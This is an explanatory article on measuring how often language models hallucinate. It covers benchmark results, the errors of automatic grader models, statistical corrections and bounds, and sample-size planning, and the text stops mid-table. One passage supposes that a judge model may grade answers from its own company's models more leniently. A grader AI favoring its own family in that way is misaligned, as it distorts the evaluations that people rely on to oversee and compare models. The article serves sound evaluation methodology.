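Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests whether models make up evidence when given a long document. Each of its 204 questions asks for evidence about a metric that doesn't appear in the document, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model doesn't make any up. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM 5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but unlike the others it ran as an agent, which probably let it search the document in several steps.

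*Calling the AI bluff* (September 2026) tested whether models that extract data from web pages leave a field empty when the page doesn't contain the answer. It comes from Earn an Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents sell services to one another. Each test used two nearly identical pages, one with the answer and one without, and both had a decoy that a model could mistake for the answer. A page with no current price might say "Was $493.00", and one with no author might name the person who checked the facts.

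The instructions told the models to use "null", meaning an empty value, for any field whose value wasn't on the page, and not to guess. The marketplace then repeated the test without that sentence. Across 16 models, the share of missing fields that the models filled in was 20.2% with the sentence and 70.7% without it. Results for six of them were:

| Missing fields filled in | With the instruction | Without it |
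|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 of 36 | 25 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 of 36 | 25 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 19 of 36 | 35 of 36 |

The sentence forbids guessing and makes clear that an empty field is acceptable. Without it, filling every field with the closest available value might be a reasonable reading of the request. The 70.7% therefore partly measures how models interpret an unclear request. The 20.2% is harder to excuse, because the request clearly allowed an empty field.

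The test is small, with one run per model, so the order of the models in the middle of the table means little. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash's single error in 36 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 14%. The published scores cover only the pages where the answer was missing, so they don't measure how often a model left a field empty when the page contained the answer.

Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 invented nothing when Eliav asked them for facts missing from a fictional catalog, but here they filled in 14% and 22% of the missing fields. The decoys may explain the difference, because an old price looks like a plausible value for an empty price field. Models may also be more likely to supply a value when filling in a form than when answering a question. A developer who tests a retrieval system only with questions unrelated to the documents could therefore underestimate how often it hallucinates.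 A better test uses questions for which the documents contain only a near miss, such as last year's revenue or the dose for a different age group.

The marketplace also tested three commercial web-extraction services with the same instruction. ScrapeGraphAI filled in 7 of 31 missing fields, ScrapingBee 16 of 36 and Firecrawl 24 of 36. Most of the models did better when given the plain text of the page. Customers usually can't see which model such a service runs or what other instructions the model gets, so asking the service not to guess may have less effect than asking a model directly.

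## How far can automatic graders be trusted?

Automatic graders can compare setups that hallucinate often, but they can't show on their own that a setup almost never does. Most published hallucination rates come from a grader that is itself a language model, because checking by hand is slow. Wrongly flagging 2% of sound answers hardly matters when 40% of answers are hallucinated, but when only 0.5% are, most of the flagged answers are sound.

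### From a response to a rate

For a closed-book question with one short answer, the grader only has to compare the response with a reference answer. Longer responses usually go through four steps:

1. A model splits the response into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own.
2. Software looks for evidence about each claim, on the web or in a supplied document.
3. A judge model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
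4. The tester divides the number of unsupported claims by the number of claims checked.

The first step, splitting a response into claims, can introduce errors. Suppose a response about the Curie family includes the sentence "She shared the 1935 chemistry prize with her husband." This is true of Irène Joliot-Curie. If the splitting model replaces "she" with "Marie Curie", the judge will correctly reject the resulting claim, even though the response never made it.

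The rate also depends on how finely the model splits the text. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1912" has one error, the last date, which should be 1911.

| Claims after splitting | Number of claims | False claims | Claim-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Her birth; her prizes | 2 | 1 | 50% |
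| Her birth; the physics prize; the chemistry prize | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Place of birth; year of birth; each prize; the year of each prize | 6 | 1 | 17% |

The response-level rate is the same in every row, because the response contains an error however the model splits it.

*HalluHard* treats each cited legal authority and what the response says about it as one claim, and fails the claim if any part is unsupported. If one of four details is wrong, the whole claim counts as false, while a grader that checks each fact separately would count one error in four. Two graders can therefore agree about every fact and still report very different hallucination rates.

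### Search snippets and full sources

Many testers use SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced with the LongFact questions. For each claim, a model writes a search query and receives short extracts from Google results. It does this five times, using the earlier results to write each new query, and then decides whether the extracts support the claim.

SAFE's method of checking claims against extracts works well for facts that an encyclopedia states in one sentence. But an extract may leave out the table or footnote that confirms a claim, so SAFE can reject a true claim. It can also accept a false one if an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it.

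*HalluHard*'s judge opens the sources. It searches up to five times per claim, stopping once a model rates the evidence sufficient, and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF at each step. The judge then reads only the passages that software picks out as most similar to the claim, up to about 1,500 words in total, so it could miss a qualification elsewhere in the paper. If the judge can't decide, a second model with its own search tool takes over.

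Two students labeled about 120 claims from ten research responses, and the *HalluHard* team compared three automatic graders with their consensus:

| Agreement | Does the citation match a real source? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard*'s judge with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
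| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE does almost as well as the others at checking whether a source exists, since an extract is usually enough to show that. It falls further behind at checking content, which requires the text of the paper. *HalluHard*'s judge also cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model.

The 6-point gap between *HalluHard*'s judge and SAFE on content is only about seven claims out of 120, so another ten responses might narrow or reverse it. The judge's higher agreement on references doesn't show that it is better than a person, because the consensus had already settled the students' disagreements.

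Short answers are easier to grade. The grader that Zhao and colleagues used did better in a larger check, with 2 disagreements in 300, but it had reference answers and didn't need to find or interpret evidence.

### What an F1 score of 0.93 means

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked dozens of models for a biography of himself, so he could check their answers unusually reliably. He marked the false statements, such as awards he had never won and the wrong year for his doctorate. He then gave each biography to five judge models, with a list of the false statements found across all the biographies, and asked which of those statements it contained.

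Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.93, which is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. Its precision (the share of the statements it flagged that were really errors) was 98.7%, and its recall (the share of the errors that it flagged) was 87.5%. These figures fit a judge that found 77 out of 88 errors and raised one false alarm.

The other leading judges had lower precision. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how many errors each would have reported if the biographies contained 88:

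| Judge | Precision | Recall | Errors reported, if there were 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7% | 87.5% | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 92.0% | 113 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.7% | 87.5% | 119 |

A tester who used GPT-5.2 would have counted about half as many errors again as one who used Gemini, in the same biographies.

The task was also much easier than ordinary grading because the judges only had to match the text against known errors. Monperrus notes that they couldn't detect new ones. A high F1 on this task therefore doesn't mean that a model can tell whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

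### Why agreement is not enough when hallucinations are rare

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and hallucinates on 60 of them, a true rate of 0.6%. A useless grader that never flags anything would agree with a perfect human checker 99.4% of the time.

Two other measures avoid this problem. *Sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flags, which is the same as recall. *Specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes. A grader with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98% would produce these results:

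| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 199 | 250 |
| Passed | 9 | 9,741 | 9,750 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

This grader catches most of the hallucinations, but it agrees with the human checker 97.9% of the time, less often than the useless grader does. Four out of five of its flags are false alarms, so it reports a hallucination rate of 2.5%, about four times the true rate.

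*HalluHard*'s 87.9% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how its judge would perform on a setup that rarely hallucinates. The check used research answers, where most models in the benchmark hallucinated on more than three-quarters of claims. Agreement on such answers depends mainly on how often the judge catches hallucinations (sensitivity), while the accuracy of a very low measured rate depends mainly on how rarely it flags correct claims (specificity).

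### Correcting the observed rate

The observed rate combines hallucinations that the grader caught with sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction in 1978 for imperfect tests. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add to more than 1, which means the grader does better than chance. In the example, the true rate is (0.025 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.005/0.83, or about 0.6%.

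The result depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 99%, the true rate would be about 1.8%. If it were 97%, false alarms alone would produce more flags than the grader raised, so the formula would give a negative number, which the tester should read as zero. Uncertainty of one percentage point either way in the specificity therefore leaves the true rate anywhere from 0 to about 1.8%.

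The same grader, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, overstates true rates below about 12% and understates those above. A true rate of 50% would appear as 43.5%. Grader errors also hide progress when true rates are low. If a developer halved the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate would fall only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

This correction is still needed when judges have better instructions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites evidence that judges still make mistakes after developers optimize their prompts or train them to match human labels.

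### Measuring the grader's mistakes

A tester can estimate how often a grader raises false alarms and how often it misses hallucinations by having people check a sample of the graded answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample has to include flagged answers, to find the false alarms, and unflagged answers, to find the missed hallucinations.

Suppose that people check all 250 flagged answers in the example and a random 1,000 of the 9,750 unflagged ones. They find 51 hallucinations among the flagged answers and one among the unflagged. Since they checked about a tenth of the unflagged answers, that one stands for about 10:

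- There are about 51 + 10 = 61 hallucinations in total, a true rate of 0.6%.
- The sensitivity is about 51/61, or 84%.
- The specificity is about 9,740/9,939, or 98%.

If the tester forgot to scale up the unflagged answers, the sensitivity would appear to be 51/52, or 98%. The estimate of 10 missed hallucinations is very uncertain because it rests on a single case. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost none to about 54, which puts the true hallucination rate between about 0.5% and 1.1%.

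In this batch, the tester gets the true rate by counting and doesn't need the correction formula. The formula is useful when the tester applies the measured error rates to a new batch that people haven't checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this works even if the new batch has a different hallucination rate, as long as the grader is as likely as before to flag a hallucinated answer and to pass a sound one. That condition can fail if, for example, the new answers are longer or come from a different field.

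### How grader errors widen the interval

An interval that treats the grader as perfect, or its error rates as known exactly, will be too narrow. Lee and colleagues add up the uncertainty from the test and from the human check. In terms of hallucinations, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)<sup>2</sup> × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*<sub>sound</sub> + *h*<sup>2</sup> × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*<sub>hall</sub>] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

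Here *o* is the observed rate, *h* the corrected rate, *n* the number of answers graded, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity. The two *m*'s are the numbers of sound and hallucinated answers that people checked. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the 95% interval extends about two standard deviations on either side of the corrected rate. The figures below don't include the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples.

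For 10,000 graded answers, an observed rate of 2.5% and 100 known hallucinations to test sensitivity, the intervals are:

| Sound answers that people checked | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0 to 2.1% |
| 5,000 | 0 to 1.2% |
| Both error rates known exactly | 0.2% to 1.0% |

With 500 sound answers, more than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. Having people check more sound answers would therefore narrow the interval, but grading another 100,000 answers automatically would barely change it.

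When hallucinations are this rare, the corrected rate can be less precise than an estimate made without the grader. If the tester ignored the grader and had people label 500 random answers, the margin would be about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues found that the correction improves most on human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. For rare hallucinations, it is better to use the grader to choose which answers people check, as in the example with the 250 flagged answers.

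Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two responses. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true share of wins 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The experiment supports the statistical method, but the votes measured preference, so they don't show how well any model detects hallucinations.

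### Wrong reference answers

The correction assumes that the human labels are right. If people check answers against the same faulty reference answers the grader used, they will repeat its mistakes.

About 3% of the reference answers in SimpleQA are wrong, according to an estimate that *HalluHard* cites. A model that answered all 4,326 questions correctly would therefore be marked wrong on about 130. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, so up to about 60% of its apparent errors could be due to wrong reference answers. Wrong reference answers can also raise a model's score. If the reference answer came from a web page with a wrong date, a model that learned the same date will get credit for a hallucination.

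People have to check the original sources to find these errors, particularly when several strong models give the same answer and it is marked wrong. But if they recheck only the answers marked wrong, they will correct the errors that lower models' scores and miss the ones that raise them.

Inaccessible sources cause a related problem. *HalluHard* tells its judge to report a technical failure, rather than a hallucination, if a website blocks access. This avoids penalizing the model for a broken link, but readers can learn little from the resulting rate about claims whose sources are hard to open.

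### Graders that favor their own family

A grader may also be more lenient toward models from the company that made it. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 1%, and the grader's sensitivity is 85% for both. If its specificity is 99% for answers from its own company's model and 97% for answers from the other model, the observed rates would be 1.8% and 3.8%. The other company's model would appear to hallucinate about twice as often.

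Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a way to reduce judges' bias toward models from their own company. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge makes each decision, so the others can't outvote it, but each judge grades only part of the test. This spreads any favoritism among the three companies, though models from other companies still have no judge from their own family.

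AA-Omniscience has a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which also grades OpenAI's models and could favor them. The risk is greater in *HalluHard*, where GPT-5-mini grades long answers from GPT models and their competitors. Judging a long answer leaves more room for bias than comparing a short one with a reference. A tester could check for favoritism by measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model family, but *HalluHard*'s ten human-checked responses are too few for that.

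### When the grader changes

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience. It chose Luna partly for its strong agreement with human judgment, and it updated all its published results. The changelog in its methodology lists this switch and an earlier one, which Artificial Analysis had to make because Google was retiring the grader at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

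Artificial Analysis described the effect as small because most models' scores on its Intelligence Index moved by less than a point. But the hallucination rate made up only 4% of the Index at the time, so a 10-point change in a model's rate would have moved its score by 0.4 points. The company didn't say how much the hallucination rates themselves changed. Anyone comparing a rate published in July 2026 with one from September should therefore check that the same model graded both.

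Small differences between graders matter most for the models with the lowest hallucination rates. If Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy is 48%, its 4% hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' current results page represents about 60 wrong answers. If the grader had mistaken 2% of the model's roughly 1,500 abstentions and partial answers for wrong answers, those mistakes would account for half of the 60.

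OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra shows how unstable a low published rate can be. According to Fortune, the hallucination rate given for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI gave no specific reason, but said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that scores often shift just before a launch, and that randomness in the judge is one possible cause. Noise of a few points is as large as the whole rate OpenAI reported for Astra, though it would be tolerable for a rate of 40%. The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't work out how much of the change could be due to chance.

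## How many answers must be checked to support a very low rate?

A tester needs about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations to support the claim that a setup hallucinates on less than 0.1% of questions. This assumes that the answers are independent and the grader makes no mistakes. Answers are rarely independent, so the tester usually needs more of them.

### What a clean test supports

If a setup's true hallucination rate is *p*, each answer has a probability of 1 − *p* of being sound, and *n* independent answers are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

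(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, checking 100 answers and finding no hallucinations supports only the claim that the rate is below about 3%.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

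If the tester finds one hallucination, the bound is the rate at which one or none would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05

This gives about 4.7/*n*, and the same method gives about 6.3/*n* for two hallucinations.

| Hallucinations found | Bound with 100 answers | With 1,000 | With 3,000 | Answers needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
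| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.63% | 0.21% | about 6,300 |

These bounds come from the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. They are one-sided because the tester only wants to know how high the rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper bound to about 3.7/*n* when a test finds no hallucinations.

A model with a low hallucination rate will often make no errors on a small test by chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this chance for tests of harmful outputs, and the same calculation applies to hallucinations. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of making no errors on a 520-question test and a 12% chance on a 2,100-question test. The test needs 2,995 questions to bring that chance below 5%.

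A clean test, meaning one with no hallucinations, is even worse at distinguishing two low rates. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 questions is 77% as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. A clean result would need to cover about 4,600 questions to be ten times as likely at the lower rate.

The bound also depends on whether the tester counts all questions or only those the model answers. If a model abstains on half of 3,000 questions and answers the rest correctly, the tester can conclude that its error rate is below about 0.1% across all questions, but only below about 0.2% when it answers, because it gave just 1,500 answers.

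### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars use the normal approximation, which puts the 95% interval at

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/*n*)

With no errors, the 95% normal-approximation interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the setup never hallucinates. With one error in 3,000 answers, it runs from −0.03% to 0.10%, while the exact two-sided interval runs from about 0.001% to 0.19%.

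*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many specialized tests have only tens or hundreds of questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

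When errors are rare, even a test with hundreds of answers can be too small. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, examined a true rate of 0.5%. The normal interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because a test of this size finds exactly one error about 15% of the time, and the interval for one error just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials but just misses it with 592. Whether a test is large enough depends on the expected number of errors, which is only about three here.

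Bowyer et al. and Brown et al. both consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no errors. But Brown et al. also found that the Wilson interval can contain the true rate much less often than it should when that rate is very close to zero. The exact interval always contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, so it is the safer choice for a claim that a setup almost never hallucinates.

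Testers can also use a Bayesian interval. If they start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a test that finds no hallucinations gives almost the same upper bound as the rule of three.

### Claims in the same answer

All these formulas assume that one error doesn't make another more likely, but errors often cluster within an answer. If a model gets the first claim right, the second is also more likely to be right, so checking it gives less new information.

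The *design effect* measures how much this matters. Suppose each answer contains *m* claims, and the correlation between any two claims in an answer is ρ. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the claims in an answer are always all true or all false. Compared with independent claims, the variance of the measured rate is larger by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Checking 3,000 claims in 600 answers therefore gives about as much information as checking 3,000/2.2 ≈ 1,360 independent claims.

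Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies from answer to answer. For 3,000 clean claims with the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 0.16%. Putting 1,360 into the rule of three gives 0.22%, but Kaur warns against this because the design effect describes variance and the exact interval requires a count of independent trials.

When a test finds no errors, the tester can't measure the correlation between errors and has to estimate it from other data, such as results for a setup that hallucinates more. That estimate may not apply to the setup being tested, because the effect of correlation can depend on what is being measured. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 rows that was worth about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

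A more cautious approach is to count answers. If none of the 600 answers contains a hallucination, the response-level rate is below about 0.5%. Because each answer has the same number of claims, the claim-level rate must be below that too, however correlated the claims within an answer are.

The design effect varies greatly between tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no effect in Chatbot Arena votes, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice. Python software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered intervals from a table of individual results.

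### Questions that fool almost every model

Errors can also cluster by question. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no one could satisfy. Some asked for an impossible algorithm, and others named a software package that doesn't exist. The right response was usually to point out the problem. The models produced code with invented content 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the remaining responses were sound in another way, such as correcting a misspelled package name.

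Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. Of the 270 prompts, 33 led at least 16 of the 17 models to hallucinate, while 10 led none to do so. For example, 16 models responded to a request to use `dotenv-vault-lite` as if the package existed, though nobody has published it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip for it.

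Similar prompts also tended to fail together. Ten of the 12 prompts about nonexistent JavaScript packages each led at least 16 models to treat the package as real, whereas models rarely made this mistake with misspelled package names. A tester who generates 3,000 questions from 30 templates may therefore have far less information than 3,000 independent questions would provide. If all the templates happen to be easy, the test will find few or no hallucinations, however many questions each template produces.

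The 34% measures how far different models agree on which prompts are difficult, not the correlation between claims in one answer, so it doesn't belong in the formula above. Dasu and colleagues' hallucination rates are also a poor guide to everyday programming, because all of these requests were deliberately impossible to satisfy. On 91 similar requests that the models could satisfy, they hallucinated 5% of the time.

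Dasu and colleagues used a bootstrap to allow for differences between prompts. A bootstrap draws a new set of prompts at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate. Doing this many times shows how much the rate varies. For MiniMax-M3, the best model, the rate was 23%, with an interval of 18% to 28%. A bootstrap doesn't help when a test finds no hallucinations, because every new set drawn from it will also have none.

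### Why repeating a question doesn't replace new questions

A tester with only 100 questions could ask each one 30 times to get 3,000 answers. Suppose that one question in every 1,000 always makes the model hallucinate and the others never do. A set of 100 questions has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones, in which case the tester will find no hallucinations however often they repeat the test. With 3,000 different questions, the chance of missing all the bad ones is only 5%.

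If every question instead had the same 0.1% chance of causing an error each time, repeated questions would be as informative as new ones. Real models fall between these extremes. Miller splits the variance of a measured score into two parts:

variance = (variation between questions + variation between answers to the same question/*K*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of times the model answers each one. Raising *K* reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third, and further repetition can't bring the total cut above two-thirds.

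The design effect leads to the same limit. Repeated answers to one question are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, so the ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

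Asking the same question many times is useful when that particular question matters. If thousands of people will ask a health chatbot about the maximum dose of paracetamol, the developer should know whether it gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 tries. But a result with no wrong answers would apply only to that question.

### Comparing two setups

A developer may want to know whether a change, such as adding web search, halves a hallucination rate from 1% to 0.5%. If each condition gets its own random sample of questions, the number of answers needed per condition is

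*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]/(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 4,700 answers per condition, or 9,400 in total. On average, the developer would find 47 hallucinations in one sample and 23 in the other. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 47,000 answers per condition.

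Miller's rule of thumb that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions comes from an example with a difference of 3 percentage points, six times the size of a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur found that none of eight widely used safety tests had 80% power to detect that smaller fall. The largest, with 2,100 questions, had 59% power.

Asking both conditions the same questions usually requires fewer. A question that causes a hallucination under both conditions, or under neither, doesn't affect the difference between the rates, so the random variation comes only from questions on which the two disagree. The more their errors overlap, the less they disagree:

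| Questions answered wrongly under both conditions | Wrong only at the 1% condition | Wrong only at the 0.5% condition | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (independent errors) | 0.995% | 0.495% | about 4,700 |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | about 2,200 |
| 0.5% (complete overlap) | 0.5% | 0% | about 1,600 |

Each condition still has to answer every question, so the middle row requires about 4,400 answers in total. Dasu and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap is often large, because many models failed on the same prompts. This clustering makes a comparison more precise, even though it makes a single rate less certain. The developer needs each question's result under both conditions to gain that precision, so two published percentages aren't enough, even if they come from the same test.

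### Stopping early and choosing a winner

A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good will wrongly claim a low rate more often than the stated confidence level allows. Suppose the tester wants a 95% upper bound below 0.1%, and stops at 3,000 answers if there are no errors, at about 4,700 if there is one, and at about 6,300 if there are two. Each check on its own would wrongly pass a setup with a true rate of 0.1% only 5% of the time. With all three checks, the setup passes about 9% of the time, and each further check raises that chance.

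One solution is to fix the number of answers in advance. Another is to use an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average if the true rate is 0.1% or more. For example, the tester might multiply the score by 1.0008 for every sound answer and by 0.2 for every hallucination. If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check it after every answer and stop when it gets there. A test with no hallucinations then takes about 3,750 answers, compared with 3,000 when the number is fixed in advance, and each hallucination adds about 2,000. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to build intervals for language model tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring.

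Choosing the best of many setups causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of model and instructions on 300 questions each, and every combination has a true hallucination rate of 1%. Each has a 5% chance of producing no hallucinations in its test, so if the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one combination produces none. If the developer reports only that one, the rule of three gives a rate "below 1%", which is wrong. The same error can occur if the developer keeps adjusting the instructions and rerunning the same questions until no answer contains a hallucination.

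The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of setups, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 setups, each one is tested at 0.25%, which raises the bound for a test with no errors from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*. It is often better to choose a setup on one set of questions and then test only that setup on new ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does this with rules for when a model should abstain, choosing the thresholds on one set and freezing them before the final check. The final sets were small, so the bounds are loose. No errors in 41 cases gave a bound of 7%, and none in 22 gave 13%.

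### Oversampling risky questions

If a tester knows where errors are likely, checking more of those questions can save work. Suppose that 5% of the questions to a health chatbot concern drug interactions, which are risky, and the other 95% are routine. A random sample of 4,000 would contain only about 200 risky questions, so the tester checks 2,000 of each kind:

| | Share of real questions | Checked | Hallucinations | Rate |
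|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Routine | 95% | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |

Dividing the 40 hallucinations by the 4,000 answers checked gives 1%, which is far too high because risky questions made up half of the sample but only 5% of real questions. Weighting each group's rate by its share of real questions gives 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.1%.

The tester still can't claim an overall rate close to 0.1%. By the rule of three, 2,000 routine answers with no hallucinations are consistent with a rate of up to 0.15% on routine questions, which would add 0.14 percentage points to the overall rate. One hallucination on a routine question would also raise the overall estimate about as much as 19 on risky questions. Oversampling gives a much better estimate for the risky questions, but a low bound on the overall rate still requires thousands of routine ones.

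### Failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling

The rule of three becomes impractical for very low rates. Supporting a bound of one in a million would require checking about 3 million answers and finding no hallucinations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that even a one-in-a-billion failure matters if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

Testers can study such failures with *importance sampling*, which applies the same weighting to individual outputs. They sample from an altered model that fails more often and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model produces a certain false answer once in a million tries and the altered model produces it once in 100, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs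 in Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to inputs, drawing more of those likely to trigger a rare output.

Importance sampling can be very inaccurate if the altered model almost never produces a kind of failure that the original model does. The estimate is then usually too low, but on the rare occasions when that failure appears, its huge weight makes the estimate far too high.

Other methods don't need a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and regularly shift effort to partly written answers that seem, from the model's internal activations, to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one answer in 100 reaches the first step, one in 100 of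 those reaches the second, and one in 100 of those reaches the third, the probability of the event is one in a million.

These methods mainly target harmful outputs or specific words, which are easier to recognize automatically than false claims. To use them for hallucinations, a tester would still need a reliable way to check each answer. Some of the methods also require access to the model's probabilities or internal activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

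## What would show that one setup rarely hallucinates, and do published claims meet that standard?

A low hallucination rate is convincing if the tester fixes the setup and the definition in advance, draws the questions at random from real use, checks the grading, and reports how often the model abstains. None of the best-known published rates fully meets this standard. OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations use the most realistic questions, but in one check the grader disagreed with people on about a quarter of the claims.

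Suppose an insurer claims that its chatbot hallucinates in fewer than 0.5% of answers when it is given only text, under 20,000 tokens, and uses extended reasoning. The insurer's software puts policy documents in the chatbot's context, and the chatbot uses them to answer customers' questions, such as whether a policy covers a burst pipe.

### Making the claim testable

Almost every word of the claim allows more than one reading, so the insurer has to settle the details before the test:

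| Words in the claim | What the insurer has to specify |
|---|---|
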